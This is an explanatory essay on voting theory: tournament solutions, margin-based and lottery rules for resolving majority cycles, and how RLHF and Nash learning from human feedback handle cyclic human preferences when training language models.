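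In Minneapolis, each of the three candidates in the cycle also beat both candidates outside it. The top cycle and the other four sets therefore all contain just those three. This happens whenever the top cycle has three members. They must form a three-way cycle, and no outsider beats any of them, so candidates outside the cycle can't affect which of them a rule chooses. The five sets can differ only when the top cycle has at least four members. Seedig notes that it very rarely has more than three in real data, so the choice among these five rules will seldom matter to a group that elects people to office.

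### Contests decided by coin tosses

The theoretical results seem to show the opposite. They mostly concern tournaments in which a fair coin toss decides each pair. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) summarizes them. In 2008 Mark Fey showed that the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set almost always keep every option as the number of options grows. Scott and Fey showed the same for the minimal covering set in 2012. The bipartisan set keeps half the options on average.

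The result for the uncovered set follows from a short calculation. For *x* to cover *y*, *x* must beat *y*, which has probability 1/2, and no third option can both lose to *y* and beat *x*. Each third option does both with probability 1/4, so with *m* options, *x* covers *y* with probability 1/2 × (3/4)^(*m*−2). This probability shrinks much faster than the number of pairs grows. The expected number of pairs in which one option covers the other is about 4.5 with ten options, 1.1 with twenty, 0.14 with thirty and 0.001 with fifty. With fifty options, the uncovered set keeps all of them more than 99.8% of the time.

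An option belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of at least one chain that no other option can extend upward. With 1,000 options, each option is at the top of about 370 billion chains of fourteen, on average. An option outside a chain beats all fourteen of its members with probability 1/2¹⁴, so the probability that at least one outside option can extend the chain is only about 6%. With so many chains, an option is very likely to be at the top of at least one that cannot be extended.

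The minimal covering set can exclude options only if its members cover every outsider. A small set is unlikely to do this because it has so many outsiders. Three options in a cycle cover a random outsider with probability 1/2, so on a menu of fifty they cover all 47 others with probability 1/2⁴⁷, or about one in 140 trillion. A large set has fewer outsiders, but each is harder to cover, because a member cannot cover an outsider that beats any option the member loses to. Scott and Fey's theorem rules out sets of every size in between.

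The bipartisan set differs in that it can exclude an outsider that no single member covers. As shown earlier, reversing all of an outsider's results changes whether the set excludes it. If coin tosses decide the results, the original and reversed results are equally likely, so the set excludes each outsider with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the set's size.

This also gives the probability of each possible bipartisan set. Let *f*ₖ be the probability that the bipartisan set of a menu of *k* options contains all of them. Then a particular set of *k* options from a menu of *m* options is that menu's bipartisan set with probability *f*ₖ/2^(*m*−*k*).

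1. A single option always forms the bipartisan set of its own menu, so *f*₁ = 1.
2. On a menu of three, each option is the whole bipartisan set with probability 1/4. The remaining 1/4 must belong to the full menu, so *f*₃ = 1/4.
3. On a menu of five, the five single options account for 5/16 and the ten sets of three for 10/16, which leaves *f*₅ = 1/16.
4. Continuing in this way gives *f*ₖ = 1/2^(*k*−1) for every odd *k*. Every set with an odd number of members is therefore equally likely to be the bipartisan set.

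Fisher and Reeves published this distribution in 1995. The bipartisan set is more selective than the other four sets, but with 100 options it usually still has between 40 and 60 members.

### Why coin tosses mislead

If a coin toss decided each contest, three options would form a cycle 25% of the time. But when the same voters decide every contest, the results are not independent. Suppose every voter ranks the three options at random. A voter who ranks *a* above *b* also ranks *a* above *c* two times in three, so an option that wins one contest is more likely to win its other one. In a large electorate of this kind, the options form a cycle about 9% of the time.

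Real voters also tend to agree about how the options relate to one another, even when they disagree about which is best. Suppose the options lie on a line from left to right, and each voter likes options less the farther they are from his or her favorite in either direction. If the voters are ordered by their favorites, the middle voter's favorite beats any option to its left, because the middle voter and everyone to the right prefer it. It beats any option to its right because the middle voter and everyone to the left prefer it. Preferences of this kind are called **single-peaked**, and with an odd number of voters they always produce a Condorcet winner.

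Weaker patterns in voters' preferences also make a strong candidate more likely. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) describes 480 artificial elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, generated in many different ways. Of these, 264 had a Condorcet winner, and in 449 the best candidate had a Copeland score of at least 90. If coin tosses decided each pairwise contest, the best of 100 candidates would usually beat only about 62 others, and a Condorcet winner would be practically impossible.

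A Condorcet winner can exist even when many of the other options form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank AI responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But such a cycle need not affect the choice if some other response beats every response in it.

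### Simulated voters

Seedig and Felix Brandt ran simulations to find out what happens between these extremes. They used 51 voters and up to 30 options, and averaged the size of each choice set over 100 runs for each of eight models:

- In one model, voters rank the options at random.
- In two **urn models**, voters tend to copy rankings that earlier voters have drawn. The models differ in how strong this tendency is.
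- In two **Mallows models**, voters' rankings scatter around a common ranking, or around one of four.
- In a spatial model, voters and options are points on a plane, and voters prefer nearer options.
- In a noise model, there is one correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability 0.55.
- In the last model, coin tosses decide the contests directly.

In the models where every voter has a consistent ranking, every solution except the top cycle excluded at least 75% of the options on average when there were at least ten. These solutions chose especially small sets in the spatial model. The top cycle excluded hardly any options unless there was a Condorcet winner.

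The uncovered set and the Banks set were about equally selective. The minimal covering set was smaller than both, although the inclusions between the sets do not guarantee that it will be smaller than the Banks set. The bipartisan set was smaller still, and Copeland's rule was more selective than all five sets.

These averages make the sets look more selective than they are when there is no Condorcet winner, which is when a group needs a tournament solution. Many of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, and in those every solution returned one option. If half the elections in a model have a Condorcet winner and the overall average is 2.5 options, the average in the other half is four.

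The noise model shows that the sets stay small only if the contests depend on one another, even when the contests are lopsided. With 51 voters, the majority judges each pair correctly about 76% of the time, but voters judge every pair separately, so the contests are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin. Even if *x* is better than *y*, each third option has at least a 5% chance of losing to *y* and beating *x*. With enough options, at least one almost certainly does, so *x* does not cover *y*. In the simulations, the results for this model resembled those for fair coins, although the bipartisan set kept fewer than half the options.

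Seedig concludes that, apart from the top cycle, these solutions select sets of similar enough size that a group should choose among the solutions based on their other properties. The election data support this advice, since the five sets are the same in most real cycles. The narrowing does not depend on voters agreeing with one another, since these solutions also excluded at least 75% of the options on average when voters ranked the options at random.

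### Committees in the laboratory

Researchers have also tested whether committees whose members have conflicting aims choose uncovered options. In a typical experiment, each member has an assigned ideal point on a plane and earns more money the closer the committee's decision is to it. Members propose points and vote by majority rule. In 2006 Bianco, Lynch, Miller and Sened reanalyzed earlier experiments of this kind by computing the uncovered set for each one.

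McKelvey's bound, which uses the yolk, is too loose to test on small committees. Suppose five members have ideal points at the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the center. The radius of the yolk is then about 0.31, so the bound places the uncovered set within 1.24 of the center, in a circle that contains the whole pentagon. For any point outside the pentagon, there is a point inside it that every member prefers, so unanimous preference already excludes every point that the bound excludes.

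Bianco and colleagues therefore estimated the uncovered set itself. They replaced the plane with a fine grid of points, worked out which point in each pair a majority would prefer, and checked whether each point was covered, as in the five-option example. They concluded that the uncovered set predicts the committees' decisions well.

A high success rate is more impressive when the set fills less of the plane. If 90% of decisions fall inside a set that fills 10% of the available area, the prediction is strong, because decisions spread evenly over the area would fall inside only 10% of the time. The same success rate is barely better than chance if the set fills 80% of the area. The available area should exclude points that everyone would reject, since almost any theory predicts that a committee will avoid them. Even a small set with a high success rate could succeed because it is near the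 middle, so a fair test would compare it with a circle of the same area around the center.

### Dividing things among people

Agreement is hardest to find when people vote on how to divide things up, because one person's gain is often another's loss. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, Brandt and colleagues point out that cycles are more common when people vote on who gets which house than in ordinary voting. Starting from almost any assignment, a group can give a few people slightly worse houses and use the freed houses to make more people better off. Repeating such steps can lead to almost any other assignment without a majority ever opposing a step, so the top cycle is usually very large.

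An assignment is **Pareto-optimal** if no other assignment makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Letting people pick houses in turn produces such an assignment, and every Pareto-optimal assignment results from some picking order. But some orders give much better results than others.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* | *r* | *q* |
| 2 | *p* | *q* | *r* |
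| 3 | *q* | *p* | *r* |

If they pick in the order 1, 2, 3, the first person takes *p*, the second takes *q*, and the third is left with *r*, their least favorite. This assignment is Pareto-optimal, because any change would make someone worse off. But giving *r* to the first person, *p* to the second and *q* to the third would give the second and third people their favorite houses and the first person a second choice. Two of the three people therefore prefer this assignment, and it covers the original one.

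Three of the six possible assignments are Pareto-optimal, and two of those are uncovered. The other uncovered assignment gives *p* to the first person, *r* to the second and *q* to the third. In this example, the uncovered set excludes a Pareto-optimal assignment that results from an unfortunate picking order.

Brandt and colleagues compared the uncovered set with the Pareto-optimal set for every combination of preferences among five people and found that the uncovered set was usually much smaller. They also sampled 1,000 random combinations for seven people, where seven houses can be assigned to them in 5,040 ways. The uncovered set most often contained two assignments under both the Bordes and McKelvey versions of covering, and four under the Gillies version.

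Such a small set can leave out assignments that a group has good reason to want. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven people in which only two assignments are uncovered. Both give at least one person a house they rank fourth or lower, even though another assignment gives everyone one of their top three choices. Majority comparisons depend only on how many people prefer each assignment, not on how badly the others do, so the uncovered set can exclude every assignment that is best for the worst-off person.

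## How can a single option be chosen from the set that remains?

When a choice set contains several options, wins and losses can sometimes still separate them. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* ranks the options in a set by how many pairwise results would have to be reversed to remove each one. An uncovered option is removed when it can no longer reach some rival in one or two steps. In the five-option example, *a* has two such paths to every rival, while *b*, *c* and *d* each have a rival they can reach by only one path. Removing *a* therefore takes two reversals, and removing *b*, *c* or *d* takes one.

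This makes *a* the most secure choice if some results might be wrong, but *a* still loses to *d*. Its advantage also depends on the rejected option *e*, which gives *a* its second path to *b*. Without *e*, reversing one result is enough to remove any uncovered option.

Wins and losses can't separate the options in a three-way cycle, so the choice has to depend on a fixed tie-breaker, the size of the margins, a lottery or further discussion. These approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose 15 of 100 voters rank three options *abc*, 33 *acb*, 40 *bca* and 12 *cab*.

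| Result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| *a* beats *b* | 60 to 40 | 20 |
| *b* beats *c* | 55 to 45 | 10 |
| *c* beats *a* | 52 to 48 | 4 |

### Keeping the status quo or asking a chair

A group can agree in advance to keep the status quo whenever it is in the choice set, though this favors the status quo over the other options. It can instead agree to let a chair pick from the set, which favors the chair over the other members. Both methods are quick and always work in a three-way cycle that includes the status quo.

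A rule that protects the status quo also gives supporters of the status quo a reason to create cycles. Suppose *c* is the status quo and *b*, the only proposed change, beats it by 55 votes to 45. A supporter of *c* can block *b* by proposing *a*, which beats *b* but loses to *c*. The three options then form a cycle, so *c* stays in place.

Having the final say can even hurt the chair. Suppose the chair is the first of Condorcet's three voters, whose rankings are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. If everyone votes honestly, all three options are in the choice set and the chair picks *a*, the second voter's least favorite. The second voter can get a better result by reporting *cba* instead, which makes *c* a Condorcet winner and leaves the chair nothing to decide. But *c* is the chair's least favorite option. This is a version of the chair's paradox.

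### Discounting the narrowest win

Rules that use margins treat all options equally, and all voters too, and can still choose one option from most cycles. Four of these rules choose *a* in the 100-voter example.

| Rule | Method | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, also called maximin | Choose the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. | The worst defeats are by 4 for *a*, 20 for *b* and 10 for *c*. |
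| Ranked pairs | Accept wins from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. | It accepts *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, then skips *c* over *a*. |
| Schulze's rule | Rate each path of wins by its smallest margin. One option defeats another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. | The path from *a* through *b* to *c* has strength 10, and the path back has strength 4. |
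| Split Cycle | Find the smallest win in every cycle, and discard them all. Choose the options with no defeats left. | It discards *c* over *a*. |

In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) defend this approach by arguing that a bare majority should not be enough to reject an option when the group's preferences are incoherent. They would raise the required margin, but only far enough to remove the cycle. In the example, counting only wins by more than four votes leaves *a* undefeated.

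Choosing *a* also leaves the smallest majority wanting a different option. If the group chose *a*, 52 voters would rather have *c*. If it chose *c*, 55 would rather have *b*, and if it chose *b*, 60 would rather have *a*.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023) give a more general argument in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. One of their conditions, **positive involvement**, requires that adding a voter who ranks the chosen option first does not make that option lose. This excludes *b* in the example. Suppose a rule chose *b*, and five more voters arrived with the ranking *bac*. Then *a* would beat *b* by 15 votes and beat *c* by one. A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner would have to switch to *a*, so adding five voters who rank *b* first would make *b* lose.

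The same argument does not exclude *c*. New supporters of *c* could make it lose only by making *b* a Condorcet winner, which would require *b* to overtake *a*. But *b* leads *c* by less than *a* leads *b*, so *c* would overtake *b* first. Holliday and Pacuit add other conditions to exclude *c*. For example, when a voter moves a chosen option from last place to first, it must become the only winner. They prove that with three options, any rule meeting all their conditions must choose from the minimax winners. They add that this apparently matches Condorcet's own way of resolving such cycles.

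### When there are more than three options

With more options, the four rules can disagree. Minimax can elect an option that loses to every other option, as an earlier example showed. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule avoid this but violate positive involvement. Split Cycle avoids both problems, but it more often leaves several options and then needs a further tie-breaker.

Rules that choose one option more often may drop an option when a newcomer joins, even though they would choose that option over the newcomer head to head. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) shows that, with as few as four options, this sometimes happens under every rule that treats voters alike and options alike and chooses a single option whenever all the margins differ. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with seven options and looked at cases where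 Schulze's rule excluded more options than Split Cycle. In over half of them, Schulze's rule had dropped an option because of a newcomer that lost to it.

Margins don't help narrow the choice when they are all equal. In the five-option example, every win is by 101 votes and belongs to a cycle, so minimax, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle keep all five options, including *e*. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set narrow the choice to *a*, *b* and *d*.

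However, margins can distinguish cases that have the same tournament. An earlier example gave three other rankings that produce the same wins and losses, but with every voter preferring *a* to *e*. For those voters, Split Cycle excludes *e*, because any cycle containing a unanimous win also contains a smaller win.

### Do larger majorities deserve more weight?

The case for using margins is strongest when people are voting on a question with a right answer. Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of judging each pair correctly, and that before the vote either option in a pair is equally likely to be better. A majority of 52 to 48 has a 69% chance of being right, one of 55 to 45 has an 88% chance, and one of 60 to 40 has a 98% chance. If the results conflict, it makes sense to doubt the closest one.

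If the votes express only what people want, a close result is no more likely to be mistaken than a lopsided one. A larger margin still means that more people prefer the winner, but not that they prefer it more strongly. The 60 voters who prefer *a* to *b* may hardly care, while the 52 who prefer *c* to *a* may care a great deal.

Margins can also depend on who turned out. If nine more people with the ranking *bca* had voted in the example, every majority would have stayed the same, but the margins would have become 11, 19 and 13. Minimax would then choose *b* instead of *a*. Whether this is a fault depends on why those people stayed away. Their absence may be a reason to give their views less weight if they didn't care about the decision, but not if they were unable to attend.

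Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that maximal lotteries are also sensitive to the mix of voters. In their example, English and Spanish speakers compare three AI models. The English speakers rank the models 1, 2, 3 by majority. The Spanish speakers' majorities form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. All the margins are the same size. If the English speakers' share rises from 20% to 40%, the same model still wins each pairwise comparison in the combined group, but the probability that the lottery picks model 2 falls from 23% to 9%.

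One proposed remedy is a lottery that does as well as possible in whichever group it does worst. It was tested on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare AI models' answers, with the votes grouped by language. The ordinary maximal lottery chose one model with certainty, while the new lottery divided the probability among four.

The wording of a question may also change a margin. Rules that use only wins and losses ignore such a change if every majority stays the same, but when a vote is close, a change of a few votes can reverse a majority and completely change the result. If five of the 40 voters with the ranking *bca* had stayed home, *a* would have beaten *c* by 48 votes to 47 and become a Condorcet winner.

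### Why the lottery favors *c*

The maximal lottery uses the same margins as minimax but gives *a* probability 5/17, *b* 2/17 and *c* 10/17, so its most likely result is *c*, whereas minimax chooses *a*. If every win counts equally, the lottery gives each option probability 1/3.

As shown earlier, each option's probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option *c* gets the largest probability because *a*'s 20-vote win over *b* is the widest margin.

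Minimax and the lottery therefore protect against different complaints. Minimax keeps down the number of voters who would agree on a replacement once the group has decided. That number averages about 55 under the lottery, compared with 52 if the group chooses *a*. The lottery guarantees that no rival option or lottery has an advantage over it before the draw, whereas if the group announces that it will choose *a*, a majority will prefer *c*.

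### For and against deciding by lot

Brandl and colleagues begin their case for lotteries by noting that when a vote between two options ends in an exact tie, no method can choose one with certainty while treating all voters equally and both options equally. They follow Condorcet in regarding a majority cycle as a kind of tie. Maximal lotteries leave the decision to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas random dictatorship does so in almost every election. In simulations with up to 30 options, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average.

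The equal-treatment argument for a lottery is strongest in Condorcet's three-voter example, where nothing in the rankings favors any option. In the 100-voter example, the margins differ, so a group can treat everyone alike and still choose *a*. The group would need another reason to use a lottery, such as doubts about what the margins mean.

With a lottery, nobody can plan around the result until the draw, and voters may dislike the risk. Someone with the ranking *bca* might accept *c* for certain to avoid a 5/17 chance of *a*. Brandl and colleagues point out that risk matters less when a group decides often, because good and bad draws tend to balance out. They expect people to accept a lottery more readily for choosing where a small group meets each time than for electing a US president, where many would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. Ancient Athens did, however, select officials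 by lot.

The group does not have to choose at random if it can divide what it is deciding about. Brandl and colleagues suggest treating the probabilities as shares of time or money. In the example, the group could spend 5/17 of a budget on *a*, 2/17 on *b* and 10/17 on *c*.

Another objection is that leaving a decision to chance avoids responsibility for it. People can ask a chair to defend choosing *a*, but the only way to explain why a draw produced *c* is to describe the draw. The group can still explain why it allowed *c* into the draw and gave it that probability. The objection is stronger if members could have learned something relevant from further discussion. It is weaker if they have already considered everything they know and still disagree, because the group as a whole will not have accepted any reason the chair gives.

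A lottery also keeps the final step unpredictable, but this does not always prevent manipulation. Gibbard's 1977 work implies that random dictatorship is the only method that voters can never manipulate and that never chooses a Pareto-dominated option, so voters can sometimes manipulate a maximal lottery.

### Reaching the lottery through repeated choices

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to approximate a maximal lottery without collecting rankings or calculating probabilities. The process uses an urn of balls, each labeled with an option. Most rounds go as follows.

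1. A randomly selected voter draws two balls and chooses the option they prefer. This is the group's decision for that round.
2. The voter relabels the other ball with the chosen option and puts both balls back.

In a small share of rounds, someone instead draws one ball and gives it a random label. Without this step, all but one of the options would eventually disappear from the urn permanently.

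An option spreads when it does better than average against the balls now in the urn. Suppose the 100 voters start with equal numbers of balls for *a*, *b* and *c*. At first *a* spreads, because it beats *b* by far more than it loses to *c*, while *b* declines fastest. As *b* becomes rare, *c* seldom meets the only option that beats it, so *c* begins to spread at the expense of *a*. The proportions no longer tend to change only when every option breaks even on average, as in the maximal lottery.

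Brandl and Brandt prove that if there are enough balls and random relabeling is rare enough, the mix in the urn stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time. Over many rounds, the group chooses each option about as often as the lottery would. If a majority vote of all voters decides each round, instead of one voter, the process approaches the win-or-lose lottery.

The process can work quickly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one simulation with 900 voters and 50 balls, from round 177 onward, the Condorcet winner was on at least 45 balls in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters had made a choice by round 177. The process can take much longer when there is a cycle. For a cycle with the same pattern of large, medium and small margins as the 100-voter example, Brandl and Brandt ran a simulation with 50,000 balls for ten million rounds.

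The method suits a group that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, because voters can join, leave or change their minds without restarting it. It is much less suitable for a single decision, because early rounds may produce poor choices, even Pareto-dominated ones. A voter who cares only about the current round should answer honestly, but one who looks ahead may gain by answering dishonestly to change the mix in the urn.

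### Talking further

Voting again doesn't resolve a cycle unless preferences or voters change. Holliday and Pacuit suggest a runoff in which new voters can take part, but they regard this as another way of introducing chance, since nobody can predict who will vote or how.

Discussion can change preferences for better reasons. In the 100-voter example, *a* becomes a Condorcet winner if three people who preferred *c* to *a* change their minds. For *c* to become one, six people who preferred *b* to *c* must change their minds, and for *b*, eleven who preferred *a* to *b* must do so. Members might also find a fourth option that beats all three. Or they might agree on the main issue while still disagreeing about the answer. If this makes their preferences single-peaked, the cycle disappears.

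None of this is certain, so the group needs a deadline and a fallback method in case the discussion fails. The fallback affects the discussion. If it is the status quo, supporters of the status quo benefit from delay. If it is minimax, supporters of *a* have little reason to compromise. A lottery gives each side a reason to negotiate, because none can be sure of getting its favorite. The 52 voters with the rankings *bca* and *cab* might agree on *c* to avoid the chance of *a*. But 55 voters prefer *b* to *c*, so supporters of *a* could break up that agreement by offering to back *b*.

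## How do methods for training AI on human preferences treat a cycle?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer the same prompt in many ways. Developers often use **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) to train it to give answers that people like. RLHF has three steps.

1. People called labelers see two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the **reward model**, to give each response a score that predicts these choices.
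3. Developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the **reference model**.

When labelers disagree, the second step combines their preferences, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. The options are the possible responses to a prompt. A trained model may give different responses to the same prompt, so its output is a lottery over those responses.

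Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If *x* scores *g* more than *y*, the formula predicts that a share 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)) of people prefer *x*. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%.

### One score for everyone

Suppose developers know what share of people prefer each response in every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the best-fitting scores then rank responses by their **Borda score**, the share of people who prefer a response to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. If the scores predicted the wrong average for a response, adjusting its score would improve the fit, so at the best fit the predicted and actual averages are equal. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so it must also have a higher Borda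 score.

Suppose the five options in the running example are responses to one prompt, and labelers from the three blocs compare every pair equally often.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocs that prefer it, summed over its four rivals | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average share | 58% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Best-fitting score | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

If developers fully optimize the language model for these scores, it always returns *a*. The scores predict that 57% of people prefer *a* to *d*, but only 33% do.

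No other scores would reproduce all the shares. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, using a three-way cycle like the one formed by *a*, *b* and *d*. For the formula to predict that two thirds prefer *a* to *b*, *a* must score 0.69 more than *b*. Likewise, *b* must score 0.69 more than *d*, and *d* 0.69 more than *a*, so *a* would have to score 2.08 more than itself.

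Changing the formula doesn't help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that scores can rank the majority winner higher in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. A cycle would again require some response to score higher than itself, but when there is no cycle, each response's number of wins can serve as its score. In the example, the fitted scores agree with the majority on five of the ten pairs, contradict it on two, and leave three tied.

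The ranking also depends on which responses labelers see. Suppose they see four nearly identical versions of *a*, and people split evenly between any two of them. Each version then has a total of 11.5, while *d* has 12 and wins, because *d* beats *a* and is now compared with it four times. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of an answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

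Borda scores always put a response above one that everyone likes less. Real reward models can fail to do so, because changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen when a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. Their theorem does not establish how common such failures are.

### Training on majority labels

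Some developers collect several opinions on each pair of responses but keep only the majority's choice. The share of opinions favoring a response over a rival then becomes 100% or 0%, so its average share depends only on how many rivals it beats. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted scores therefore follow the Copeland ranking.

In the running example, this leaves the order of the responses unchanged, because every majority is the same size. But *a*'s lead over *b*, *c* and *d* grows from 0.27 to 0.91, because the reward model now treats every two-to-one majority as unanimous. The language model therefore moves further toward *a* with the same penalty.

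Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to contradict the case against RLHF. If only one person labels each pair, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and chooses a Condorcet winner. The link to Copeland's rule may explain why. A pair with one label looks unanimous, as does a pair labeled with the majority's choice, so a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score.

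However, a single person's choice then stands in for the majority on each pair. In the running example, a randomly chosen labeler agrees with the real majority on a given pair two times in three, so ten labels from different people would match all ten majorities less than 2% of the time. Even if all ten matched, no scores could represent the resulting cycle.

### What the penalty does

The penalty uses the **KL divergence**, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The best language model under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times *e*^(*βs*), where *s* is the response's score and *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

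With the scores in the table and a reference model that gives all five responses equally often, the trained model returns *a* 26% of the time when *β* is 1, 83% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 20. If the reference model instead returns *d* ten times as often as *a*, the trained model returns *d* more often than *a* until *β* exceeds about 8.5.

A model trained with RLHF can therefore keep giving varied responses when people disagree. But how often it gives each one depends partly on the reference model, which may be unrelated to the labelers' preferences.

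### Training against a rival model

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced **Nash learning from human feedback** (NLHF) in 2023. Developers train a preference model to predict what share of people prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a single score, so the predictions can include cycles. They then train the language model to produce responses that people prefer to a rival's, while the rival trains for the same goal. In practice, the rival is often a version of the language model itself.

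Without a penalty, this is the margin version of the game between two parties, so the solution is a maximal lottery. In the running example, the trained model returns *a*, *b* and *d* one third of the time each, and no rival has an advantage over this mixture. A fully optimized RLHF model always returns *a*, so people would prefer a rival that always returns *d*.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the connection between NLHF and maximal lotteries. The connection still holds when some people are indifferent between two responses, as long as they choose between them at random.

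Like any maximal lottery, a fully trained NLHF model varies its responses when there is no Condorcet winner. This gives minority preferences only limited protection, though *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents it as a way to preserve them. In the running example, the model never returns *e*, the favorite of a third of the people. If there is a Condorcet winner, the model always returns it, even if 49% of people would prefer some other response.

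Developers also use a penalty with NLHF. The game then has exactly one solution, but that solution assigns a nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce, including responses that lose to everything in the top cycle.

### Payoffs that keep the model inside the top cycle

The same paper proves that without a penalty, NLHF uses only responses from the top cycle, or Smith set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked what other payoffs would guarantee this. In their version of the game, the payoff can be any function of the share of people who prefer the model's response to its rival's. If the function has no sudden jump at 50%, the guarantee holds under exactly two conditions:

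- A share below 50% pays less than an even split.
- Gains and losses balance. For example, a 60% share pays as much above an even split as a 40% share pays below it.

To see why these conditions are sufficient, suppose a solution mixes responses from inside and outside the top cycle, and consider a model that uses only the inside responses, in the same proportions. This model breaks even against the inside part of the mixture, because gains and losses balance, and beats the outside part, because every member of the top cycle beats every outsider. It therefore beats the mixture as a whole, which is impossible if the mixture is a solution. A mixture entirely outside the top cycle can't be a solution either, because any member of the top cycle beats it.

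The guarantee can fail if losses count for more than gains. In the earlier example with 21 voters, *p*, *q* and *r* form a cycle with margins of seven votes, and each beats *s* by one vote. Suppose the payoff is the margin, doubled for a loss. Against a rival that uses *p*, *q* and *r* equally often, each of these three responses loses 7/3 on average, while *s* loses 2, the most it can lose against any rival. The safest choice is therefore *s*, the only response outside the top cycle.

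Gains and losses balance only if the preference model's two predictions for a pair, one for each response, add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not ensure this. If the predictions do add up to 100%, the guarantee holds even when the model gets the size of a majority wrong, as long as it predicts the right winner of each pair.

Shi and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds for a payoff that depends only on which response wins, even though this payoff jumps at 50%. If a win adds as much to the payoff as a loss subtracts, this is the tournament game, so the model returns exactly the responses in the bipartisan set. The choice of payoff can change which responses the model gives. In the earlier variant of the running example where *c* beats *d* by 203 votes, standard NLHF sometimes returns *c*, but the win-or-lose version never does.

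### An experiment with three colors

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted the model to choose a favorite color from red, blue and green. For each of three imaginary populations, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colors and a random person, and recording which color that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method related to NLHF.

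| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank the colors red, green, blue; three rank them blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same five people, without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| One person ranks them red, blue, green; one green, red, blue; one blue, green, red | always one color, green in the reported run | each color about 33% of the time |

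In the first population, three of the five people rank blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda totals are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so RLHF chooses red. Removing green makes RLHF choose blue, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

The third population has a cycle, and all three colors have the same Borda score. Each pair of colors appears in about 680 comparisons, so the recorded shares typically differ from the true ones by about two percentage points. This random sampling error gives one color a slightly higher score, and training turns that small lead into near certainty.

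The results match the theory closely, but the experiment used invented people and only three one-word answers. It doesn't show how much the two methods would differ on ordinary prompts, where possible responses are far more varied and the preference data cover only a few of them.

### How much value can training lose?

Comparisons show which response people prefer, but a developer may also care how much people value each response. Suppose each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number *η*. The larger *η* is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more.

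Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues on the ratio of the highest average value any response could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves. The bounds assume no penalty and a large *η*. For NLHF, the ratio is at most about *η*/2, and no method that uses only one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower ratio. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about *η* and may grow as fast as *η*².

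An example shows why even the best method can lose so much. Let *η* be 20. Suppose 57% of people value *x* at 0.1 and *y* at 0, while the other 43% value *y* at 1 and *x* at 0. People in the first group choose *x* 88% of the time, and those in the second almost always choose *y*. So *x* wins just over 50% of comparisons, and both NLHF and RLHF return it. But the average value of *x* is 0.057, while *y*'s is 0.43, about 7.5 times as high. The second group cares ten times as much as the first, but the comparisons don't measure that difference.

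NLHF has a better worst case than RLHF, but RLHF sometimes chooses the better response. Suppose people in the first population of the color experiment value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. Red, which RLHF chooses, then has an average value of 0.7, while blue, which the self-play method chooses, averages 0.6. Responses that many people find acceptable tend to get high Borda scores, and sometimes these responses are also the most valuable on average.

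With a penalty, NLHF keeps the same guarantee only against models that stay at least as close to the reference model. If the reference model rarely gives the best responses, the loss compared with those responses can be larger.

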